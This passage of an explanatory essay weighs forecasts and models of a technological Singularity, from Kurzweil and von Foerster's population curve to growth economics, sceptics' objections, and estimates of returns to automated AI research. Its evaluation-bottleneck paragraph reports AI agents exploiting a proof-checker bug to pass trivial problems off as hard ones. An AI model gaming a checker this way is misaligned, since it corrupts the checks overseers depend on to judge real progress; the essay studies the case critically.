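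At that pace, $1,000 would not buy 10^26 calculations per second until the 2070s or 2080s. Kurzweil still says 2045. For computing to reach his original threshold by then, either AI would have to speed up chip development dramatically or spending on computing would have to grow far beyond $1 trillion a year. The first possibility is the chip-technology loop that Davidson and colleagues describe, so the case for 2045 now relies more on an intelligence explosion than on the historical trend.

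The 2029 date has held up better. In the 2023 survey *Thousands of AI Authors*, AI researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. That makes 2029 early but well within the range that specialists take seriously. Hofstadter, once a firm sceptic, said in 2023 that recent AI had overturned some of his core beliefs.

Whether Kurzweil is right will depend on which version of his claim you test. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, with each judge interviewing each candidate for two hours. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but in conversations of only five minutes. The longer test looks achievable by 2029. An AI that can do everything any human can do would be much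 harder to achieve, because it would have to overcome the weaknesses in continual learning and long-range planning that Genewein and colleagues still found in 2026. It might also have to do physical work such as plumbing, depending on how literally you take "everything".

Even if human-level AI arrives in 2029, it will probably not come about the way Kurzweil described in 2005. He expected it to come from software that copied the brain's methods and ran on hardware costing $1,000. The leading models instead learned from huge amounts of text and other data, in data centres that cost billions of dollars.

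## The Singularity as a change in economic growth

Kurzweil bases his dates on the price of computing. Another group, mostly economists, looks at how fast the whole economy grows, or at population growth for periods that left no economic records. A Singularity in this sense would show up in ordinary statistics, without anyone having to measure how intelligent the machines are. This makes the claim easier to test than most others, and one well-known version has already failed.

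### Infinity on a Friday

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois announced in the journal *Science* that world population was heading for infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from about the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a hyperbola to them:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

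N is the number of people and t is the year. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that humans are different because they communicate, so a larger population can cooperate better against nature and grow faster. In their fit, the percentage growth rate is almost proportional to the population, so φ is about 2 in the growth equation from the first section.

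You can roughly reproduce the date from two population figures. If the growth rate is proportional to the population, 1/N, where N is the population in billions, falls by the same amount every year. The population was 1.625 billion in 1900 and 3.019 billion in 1960, so 1/N fell from 0.615 to 0.331, or by about 0.0047 a year. At that rate it reaches zero after another 70 years, in 2030, when the population would be infinite.

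The full fit gave a date of 2026.87 for an infinite population, plus or minus 5.5 years. That falls in mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, so the choice of day was probably a joke, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. He wanted to draw attention to population growth and did not expect the population to become infinite. His article proposed roughly halving the birth rate.

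| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2024 | 63 billion | 8.2 billion |

The curve still appeared to fit the world's population in 1990, although the growth rate had stopped rising decades earlier. Population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, when the curve required only about 1.6%. The population therefore got ahead of the curve, which did not catch up until about 1993. By then the curve required 2.9% a year and actual growth was about 1.5%. The growth rate is therefore a better test of a claim about acceleration than the total, which can stay close to the curve long after growth has begun to slow.

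The formula also fails if run backwards, since it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The physicist Victor Yakovenko refitted the data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found hyperbolic growth only from about 1700, which he attributes to industry and fossil fuels. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, accepts the mathematics but says von Foerster turned a temporary pattern into a universal law.

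### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster's team had a curve but no economic model. The economist Michael Kremer built one from two assumptions in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

The first is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. An invention costs the same however many people end up using it, so a larger population gets more inventions without having to pay more for each one:

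growth rate of technology = g × population

Here g is research productivity per person. The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. When technology improves, the same land feeds more people, and the population grows until income per head falls back to the level at which population growth stops. If land accounts for a third of production, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people. The population's growth rate is therefore also proportional to its size, as in von Foerster's curve.

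The data fit this surprisingly well. In 10,000 BC, about 4 million people were alive and the population was growing by 0.0045% a year. By 1960 there were about 750 times as many people, and the growth rate was about 450 times as high. Across 37 periods since a million years BC, Kremer found that annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people. The earliest figures are little more than guesses, but he got almost the same result using only the data since 200 BC.

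He also compared regions that were cut off from each other by rising seas at the end of the ice age. Larger regions started with more people, so the model predicts that they would develop faster. By 1500 the combined landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of size. The comparison covers only a handful of regions, which also differed in their crops and animals, but it provides evidence that a fitted curve can't.

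The same model explains why the acceleration stopped. A population can only grow so fast, and eventually technology improved faster than people could multiply. Income per head then rose instead of falling back, and richer people had fewer children. After this shift, which demographers call the demographic transition, more ideas no longer led to more people. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

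Kremer also estimated how strongly existing technology helps people invent more of it, and his figure corresponds to a φ of about 0.4. With a constant number of researchers, technological growth would therefore slow down. AI could restore the link between wealth and research, because a richer society can buy more computers to do research even if it has fewer children. A month before von Foerster's date, Li, Gao and colleagues wrote in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) that hyperbolic growth was back as "a hypothesis about software".

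### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson thinks the long acceleration was a few sudden jumps in the growth rate, with steady growth in between. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, first drafted in 1998 and later revised, fits this pattern to estimates of world output over two million years. It also includes the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

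| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | |
| Hunting and foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | about 140 to 250 times |

The economy grows exponentially within each mode, so its size never becomes infinite. A new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the economy and eventually dominates it. Hanson suggests that a new mode might become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he names machine intelligence as the likely trigger of the next one.

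The same article, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, says growth could speed up by 60 to 250 times, so an economy that doubles every 15 years would double in a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. The shorter times seem to be based on the 6.3 years in the table, the doubling time industry would reach once its transition was complete.

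Hanson's curve has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. However, his model has more adjustable parameters, which makes a close fit easier. The early output figures also come from population estimates, partly the same ones that Kremer used, so they are not independent evidence. A modeller commenting on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that sophisticated mathematics adds much to verbal debate when the data are so bad.

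We can test Hanson's model on the years since he developed it. The model puts the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2020, when world output should have been growing at about 5.5% a year, the average of the farming and industrial rates. Actual growth around then, leaving aside the pandemic, was between 3% and 4%. The forecast of the next mode is even weaker, because it depends on a future jump resembling three past ones, one of which was in brain size rather than economic output.

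The date is even less certain. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings of output as earlier modes did, it would end in 1976 or 1996 under Hanson's preferred model, and in 1963, 2032 or 2066 under a simpler version. He therefore claims only that a jump could plausibly come within about a century.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, looks for signs of an approaching jump in economic growth. He counts a Singularity as reached when growth passes 20% a year, and asks whether ever cheaper computing could push it that high. The answer depends on how easily computing can replace other things.

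Consumers may replace other goods with digital ones. Spending would then shift to the fastest-improving part of the economy until that part determined the growth rate of the whole economy. If consumers don't switch, computing becomes a smaller share of their budgets as it gets cheaper, as food did when farming became more productive.

The other possibility is that companies replace workers with machines. If capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour and companies respond by using more than 1% more capital per worker, capital's share of income rises. Production then depends more on machines, which can multiply without limit, and less on the limited supply of workers. Nordhaus worked out what each process should do to the economy and compared those predictions with US data up to the 2010s.

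| What should happen on the way to a Singularity | Did it happen? |
|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards the goods that computing makes cheap | No clear shift |
| Productivity grows faster and faster | No |
| Capital receives a rising share of national income | Yes |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | No |
| Prices of capital goods fall faster and faster | No |
| Information technology makes up a rising share of capital | Yes |
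| Wages grow faster and faster | No |

Nordhaus's wage test follows from his model, in which output per worker grows so fast that wages soar even as workers' share of income shrinks. He concluded that the Singularity was not near. Even the two trends that pointed towards it were slow enough to put it roughly a century away.

His tests are good at ruling out a gradual approach that was already under way. They are less informative about AI that can do research, because his data end before language models came into wide use. A rising capital share is weak evidence for a Singularity, because higher rents or less competition between companies can also cause it.

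### When machines do the research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which AI helps to produce goods and to do research on software, chips and everything else. Better software and chips make AI research more productive, and higher output pays for more chips. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

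In the column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that explosive growth would require AI to automate only 13% of tasks, if it automated the same share in every sector. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in chip research has about ten times the effect of automating one in the production of final goods, because chip research has met much weaker diminishing returns. In one simple simulation, where AI does all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, output reaches infinity within six years.

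The six years are an illustration, and just above the threshold the same process could take many decades. In Li and colleagues' model, improvements arrive at random, and the uncertainty about the date stays large relative to the time remaining, however close the explosion is.

The 13% figure also depends on a convenient assumption about how tasks combine. Davidson and his co-authors use a Cobb-Douglas formula, in which doing more of one task can always make up for doing less of another. The alternative is that every product needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. In the example below, AI does 13% of the work and humans do the rest at their usual speed:

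| AI's speed at its tasks | Output if tasks can replace each other | Output if tasks come in fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times human speed | 35% higher | 13% higher |
| 1,000 times | 2.5 times as high | 15% higher |
| 1,000,000 times | 6 times as high | 15% higher |

In the last column, the tasks left to humans limit output. Even infinitely fast AI could save only 13% of the working time, so output could rise by at most about 15%.

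Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti build their reply on this problem in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They call the slow human tasks "weak links" and fit their model to automation's effects on the US economy so far. Growth accelerates in their forecast, but very slowly. By 2040, output is 4% higher than it would have been without the acceleration, and by 2060 it is 19% higher.

Davidson's team agrees that weak links matter but argues that AI could keep taking over more of the remaining tasks. In the fixed-proportions example, output can rise at most 15% above its starting level, but that limit increases to ten times the starting level if AI does 90% of the work and a hundred times if it does 99%. The two sides disagree mainly about how fast AI will take over the last human tasks. History supports Jones and Tonetti's view, since companies have been automating work for two centuries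 without explosive growth. But earlier machines could not learn new jobs by themselves, so the past may be a poor guide if AI can.

### What would count, and what the figures show

These economists would recognise a Singularity at very different growth rates.

| Source | What would count | Doubling time of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Growth above 20% a year | Under 4 years |
| Hanson | A jump to a new growth mode | A week to a month |
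| Davidson and colleagues | A growth rate that keeps rising | No fixed value, but always shrinking |
| World economy in the mid-2020s | | About 21 years |

An economy that grew at a steady 25% a year would meet Nordhaus's criterion but not the other two. If growth rose slowly from 3% to 4% over several decades and kept rising, it could be explosive in the mathematical sense before anyone noticed a difference in daily life. Kremer and von Foerster set no threshold. In their models, the sign of explosive growth is a growth rate that rises with the size of the population.

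The world economy no longer shows that pattern. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that uses estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong, lists how long world output took to double each time. The doubling that ended in 1765 took 200 years, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15. The next took 20 years, and growth has not returned to its earlier pace. The International Monetary Fund puts world growth at a little over 3% in both 2024 and 2025.

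Productivity growth in the United States has looked stronger. Output per hour rose by a little under 3% in 2024, compared with an average of just over 2% a year since 1947, and it grew at an annual rate above 4% in two quarters of 2025. But quarterly figures vary widely, and productivity also grew by close to 3% a year for several years around 2000 before slowing. Nordhaus's test requires growth that keeps accelerating, so a few good years are not enough to pass it.

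Slow growth today is evidence against hyperbolic growth, but not against a sudden jump to a faster growth rate. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson expects the change to a doubling time of a month or less to take about five years, so growth statistics could look normal until shortly before the change.

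## The view that no Singularity is coming

Most sceptics argue that growth will slow too early for a Singularity, that the science will take much longer than believers expect, or that even very capable machines will change society gradually. Each of these arguments counts against some meanings of the Singularity but not others. Few sceptics claim that machines will never outperform people.

### Growth that levels off

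Many things that grow fast at first, from bacteria in a dish to sales of a new gadget, later level off along an S-curve. In the simplest kind, the logistic curve, growth slows as the quantity approaches a ceiling:

percentage growth rate = r × (1 − I/K)

Here I is the current level, K is the ceiling, and r is the growth rate when I is far below K. While I is tiny compared with K, the curve looks exponential, so early acceleration doesn't show where growth will stop. World population growth looked explosive in 1960, but the population is now levelling off.

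But the sceptics don't know where the ceiling is either. Suppose machine intelligence follows a logistic curve on some scale where the best human scores 1:

| Machine level | Growth rate if the ceiling is 10 | Growth rate if the ceiling is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% of r | 99.99% of r |
| 1 | 90% of r | 99.9% of r |
| 5 | 50% of r | 99.5% of r |
| 10 | 0 | 99% of r |

When the machines reach the human level, the two growth rates differ by only about a tenth, which noisy measurements could easily hide. Both ceilings are well above the human level. Chalmers and Hutter doubted that the real ceiling is near that level, and biology supports their doubt, because a human brain has to fit through the birth canal and runs on about 20 watts, while a large data centre uses millions of times as much power.

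The S-curve is therefore a good argument against extending a trend for decades, as Kurzweil does. It doesn't rule out a Singularity as the Singularity Institute defines it, because progress that levels off at ten times the human level would still have produced smarter-than-human intelligence. An intelligence explosion could also happen and then stop.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumption

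Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doesn't need to know where the ceiling is. He argues that believers have given no good reason to expect such fast growth for so long. As he defines it in the version of his paper published in 2024, the singularity hypothesis has three parts:

- The general intelligence of artificial agents grows because they improve themselves.
- This growth accelerates over a sustained period.
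- It continues until it causes a fundamental break in human history, with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines might come close to the human level. But he disputes the sustained acceleration, which he considers an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find because people find the easy ones first. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, but each doubling took 18 times as much research effort at the end as at the beginning.

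Bottlenecks like the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model could also slow progress, and so could physical limits. Thorstad writes that transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

He also doubts that better hardware brings proportionate gains in intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic, however, which weakens this argument. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 400 rating points, the rating rises linearly, but the program's odds against a fixed opponent rise tenfold each time.

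Thorstad then argues that Chalmers's example of Turing can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement, because it comes from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer.

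Bostrom's argument uses an equation:

growth of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Once AI does the designing, Bostrom assumes that effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. The outcome then depends on recalcitrance:

| Recalcitrance | Growth of intelligence | Result |
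|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to 1/I | Proportional to I² | Infinite at a finite date |
| Stays constant | Proportional to I | Exponential |
| Rises in proportion to I | Constant | A straight line |

Bostrom supports the first row with Moore's law. If a system's capacity doubled every 18 months under constant effort, each further unit of improvement would take less effort. Thorstad objects that the effort wasn't constant and that capacity isn't intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance is rising, so the model would not produce even exponential growth.

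His first objection is weaker than he thinks. The 18-fold increase is in the effort per doubling, and a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971. The effort per added transistor therefore fell steeply, much as Bostrom's model requires. Over those 43 years, each doubling took on average only about 15% more effort than the one before. If AI did the research, twice as much computing could run roughly twice as many AI researchers, so progress could speed up even though ideas were getting harder to find. Bottlenecks are a better argument for Thorstad, since twice as many researchers may still have to wait for the same factory.

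Even if Thorstad is right, humans might build machines smarter than themselves through decades of ordinary engineering. He sets aside the economists' claims about growth, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously.

### The complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the Singularity. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, they said, researchers must understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought that understanding the brain by 2045 would require a massive acceleration in science.

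They expected a "complexity brake" instead. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they argued that understanding the brain "is getting harder as we learn more", because the closer scientists look, the more variation they find among its neurons. So far they have been right about the brain, as Kurzweil's failed forecast for 2025 shows.

But building a mind may not require understanding one. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon replied that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. Machine learning has since provided a better reply, because developers built today's language models without a theory of the brain and can't fully explain how those models work.

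Allen and Greaves were arguing about timing. In an extract reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, they suppose that this kind of singularity "might one day occur", but only after a very long time. Similarly, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts in *The Singularity Is Far* that people might build superintelligent AI within a century, but he thinks it less likely than enthusiasts do. Neither he nor Allen and Greaves rule out a Singularity in any of the earlier senses.

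Other sceptics think machines lack something that more training won't supply. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman argues this in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), written soon after OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and released hundreds of other AI-written manuscripts. He accepts that many of the results are correct. But developers train AI to improve its score on an objective they supply, and he asks what objective would have led to the discovery of calculus or evolution.

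One answer is that natural selection had no such objective either. It favoured whatever helped animals reproduce, yet it produced brains that discovered calculus. So a process with a simple objective can lead to new concepts, although this doesn't show that current training methods will.

### Capability without power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to keep improving but don't expect a Singularity. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained under human control. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they call intelligence a "slippery" concept and split it into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is how far it can change the world around it. For example, a highly capable investment program has no power over a pension fund that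 doesn't allow it to trade.

In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish explains that people who fear superintelligence tend to assume that more capable systems will be more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor think that institutions, incentives and regulation determine how much power a system gets.

They also expect the effects of AI to take decades. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan divides the process into four stages, using software as an example: researchers invent language models, companies turn them into code editors, individuals start making simple apps, and eventually society adapts to extremely personalised software. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can move, which better technology doesn't automatically remove. For example, air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment despite the obvious drawbacks.

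In September 2025, the pair published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They say that even self-improving AI would not become superintelligent, because a better design cannot remove the external obstacles to building and deploying it. They also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion would be hard to judge, since people who donate to charity lose money but may be doing just what they want.

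The blogger Scott Alexander replied that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think we are near the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools as well as biology, and that those tools include AI. They think extra computation soon stops helping in forecasting, unlike in chess. Even if that is true of forecasting elections, it may not hold for chip design, which matters much more for an intelligence explosion.

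Slow diffusion is a strong objection to a sudden jump in economic growth, because most of the economy is made up of places that change slowly, such as hospitals, farms and schools. It is a weaker objection to an intelligence explosion, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for customers or regulators. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that, of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release.

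The essay also allows that the world could become very different. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting gradual progress over a few decades towards systems that can replace humans in much of what they do. It argues that "normal" is the wrong word for that.

### Too religious or too vague to test

Some critics see belief in the Singularity as a religion for engineers, with a promised day and eternal life. Kurzweil's father died at 57, and according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil is certain that technology will bring his father back. Thorstad quotes the young Yudkowsky, who called reaching the Singularity as fast as possible "the Interim Meaning of Life".

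A religious hope can still come true, so the religious character of hopes for the Singularity is not direct evidence about whether machines will improve themselves. It is a reason to check whether predicted dates are convenient for the people predicting them. Kurzweil, who forecasts the Singularity for 2045, was born in 1948 and would be 97 that year, so he could hope to live to see it.

Vagueness is a more serious objection. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even after someone had built AGI, people might not be able to tell. Similarly, one person interviewed by Field and colleagues said that the more concrete a threshold for triggering government action is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the intelligence explosion that people are worried about. For example, anyone can check a model's score on a coding test, but the model might reach that score without speeding up research at all. A threshold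 based on "autonomous self-improvement" is closer to that worry but much harder to measure.

The charge is fair when someone uses the word "Singularity" without saying what it means. But von Foerster's team named a date, Nordhaus chose a growth rate of 20%, and Kurzweil has a bet with agreed rules. An event can also be real without a clear boundary, as the Industrial Revolution was, even though historians can't name the year it began. The charge applies most strongly to claims about minds beyond our understanding, because humans would struggle to recognise the evidence for them.

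### What AI researchers believe

In the New York Times, Markoff (2016) wrote that most AI researchers still discounted an intelligence explosion. A survey from the same year mostly supports him. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) responded. Those who received the question on the explosion argument rated the chance that it was broadly correct:

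| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% |
| 61–80% | 17% |
| 41–60% | 21% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% |

Only 29% thought the argument more likely right than wrong, while half gave it a chance of 40% or less.

The survey also asked what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median estimate was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at everything within two years. The median chance of a dramatic increase in global technological progress was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. So respondents took large effects seriously but doubted they would come quickly. This is consistent with an earlier survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), whose respondents expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI in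 less than 30 years.

These numbers warrant some caution. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave a 50% chance of machines beating humans at every task within 45 years, but the figure rose to 122 years when the question was about automating every occupation, which is logically similar. Respondents also expected AI to take about 43 years to routinely produce theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. The manuscripts that OpenAI released ten years later suggest that 43 years was far too long, though they may not meet that standard, since mathematicians have not checked them all.

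To study the reasons behind such opinions, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Twenty described the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Yet technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Eleven interviewees mentioned limited computing power, and five mentioned limited data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from coming up with good ideas, which they often expected to be harder to automate.

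The 25 participants are not a representative sample. The team invited 182 people and found ten of the participants through personal contacts and recommendations. The proportions are therefore weak evidence about the whole field, but the disagreement between groups is informative. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections fail one after another. Academics said their profession rewards criticism, and one said that colleagues might treat anyone who raised the subject as a crackpot. The more sceptical participants pointed out that AI companies depend on investors and have good reason to exaggerate.

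## Artificial intelligence as the route, and whether its progress would feed on itself

AI attracts far more money than the other proposed routes to smarter-than-human intelligence. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading AI companies are investing more in it, relative to the size of the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. These companies also aim to automate their own research, which would create the feedback loop that Good described. Whether progress would then accelerate depends on quantities that researchers have only begun to estimate.

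### Four pathways from AGI to ASI

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways human-level AI (AGI) could lead to AI that outperforms large organisations of humans (ASI). Several could happen at once.

The most familiar approach is scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Genewein and colleagues combine three yearly trends: a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing as the year before, companies invest about 2.5 times as much in hardware, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these multiply "effective compute" by about 11 each year, which they round down to ten. At that rate, it would grow ten-billionfold in a decade.

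AI would not necessarily become ten billion times more capable. If each step in ability takes ten times as much computing, exponential growth in computing yields only steady progress. But today's abilities would become extremely cheap. Even if investment in hardware stopped growing, Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a given task to fall at least fourfold every year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

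Researchers might also change the methods. Today's leading models learn from a huge body of human-made data, get further training on particular tasks, and then stop learning. There is fairly broad agreement that this won't be enough for AGI, so many teams are trying to add working memory or the ability to keep learning. A more radical change, such as a new kind of network, could bring a sudden gain, but nobody can forecast when someone will find one.

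ASI could also emerge from a large group of AGIs, even if none is superhuman on its own. They could divide up a problem as a company's staff do. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management. However, human groups benefit from their members' different skills as well as their numbers. A million copies of one model may share the same blind spots, and it is unclear how much cleverer they would be together than a single copy.

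The last pathway is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does research that leads to better AI. Genewein and colleagues compare three forms of it with the ways in which humans became more capable:

- **Genetic** improvement changes the design of the AI, including its code and its chips.
- **Memetic** improvement works like human culture, through proofs, tools and other data that later systems can learn from. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, became superhuman by learning from its own games, with no change to its design.
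- **Cooperative** improvement comes from specialisation, which frees resources for more specialists. Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to grow his own food.

In recent history, humans have relied mainly on culture and cooperation, because human genes change slowly. An AI could use culture, cooperation and its own equivalent of genetic change. Recursive self-improvement is the only pathway that requires AI to do the research. The others could lead to artificial superintelligence with human researchers in charge throughout.

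### What could slow progress

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks, each with something that might offset it. They leave open which bottlenecks would only slow progress and which would stop it.

| Bottleneck | How it could slow progress | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Models need more good text than people write | Simulations and AI-generated data |
| Money and resources | Spending on chips and energy can't keep growing as fast | Income from AI, more efficient systems |
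| Neural networks | The current approach can't reach AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | The easy discoveries run out | Far more AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | AI recombines human concepts but can't form new ones | Learning from direct contact with the world, large groups of AIs |
| Evaluation | Nobody knows how to score general ability beyond the human level | Tests written by AI, open-ended goals |
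| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to strict limits | Competition between companies and between countries |

The abstraction barrier resembles Klainerman's doubt about whether machines can discover something like calculus. Genewein and colleagues think a model trained on as much text as developers use today, but with only the science known before Newton, would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If AI has to form new concepts from raw observations and test them in the physical world, it can't progress faster than those experiments allow. The example counts less against AI than it seems to, though, because no individual human got from pre-Newtonian science to relativity either, and it took many people more than two centuries to do so.

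The evaluation problem threatens recursive self-improvement more directly, because an AI that changes itself needs a way to tell whether the change was an improvement. Genewein and colleagues cite a case study in which AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not punish the cheats. A self-improvement loop that relied on this checker would make systems better at fooling it without necessarily improving their mathematics.

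Some researchers worry less about research getting harder. Sustaining Moore's law came to require 18 times as much research effort, and training that many extra people takes years. But a company with AI systems capable of doing research could run 20 times as many of them within hours by taking chips away from other work. The extra systems would still need time and chips to run experiments.

### The condition for acceleration

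Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They describe AI research with an equation from the economics of innovation:

growth of A per unit of time = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, which here means roughly how much useful work it can get out of a fixed stock of chips. E is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much faster progress becomes when effort increases. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace, and if it is lower, some of the extra researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

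growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

While humans do the research, the growing A^β slows progress down unless companies keep hiring. Once AI does all of it, better software provides more or better researchers on the same chips. E is then proportional to A, and apart from a constant the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

So the growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β. Chan and colleagues call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a constant rate if r equals 1, and slows if r is below 1. This model corresponds to φ = 1 + λ − β in the growth equation from the first section.

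If effort and software quality have both grown at steady rates, the ratio r is the number of times quality has doubled for each doubling of effort. With r = 1.5, one extra doubling of the AI workforce leads to 1.5 doublings of quality. Those add 1.5 doublings to the workforce, which lead to 2.25 doublings of quality, and so on. With r = 0.5, the successive gains in quality are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 doublings, and they keep shrinking toward zero.

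The AI workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens (pieces of words) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, and allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models, which may not be true of the first ones.

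### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39.

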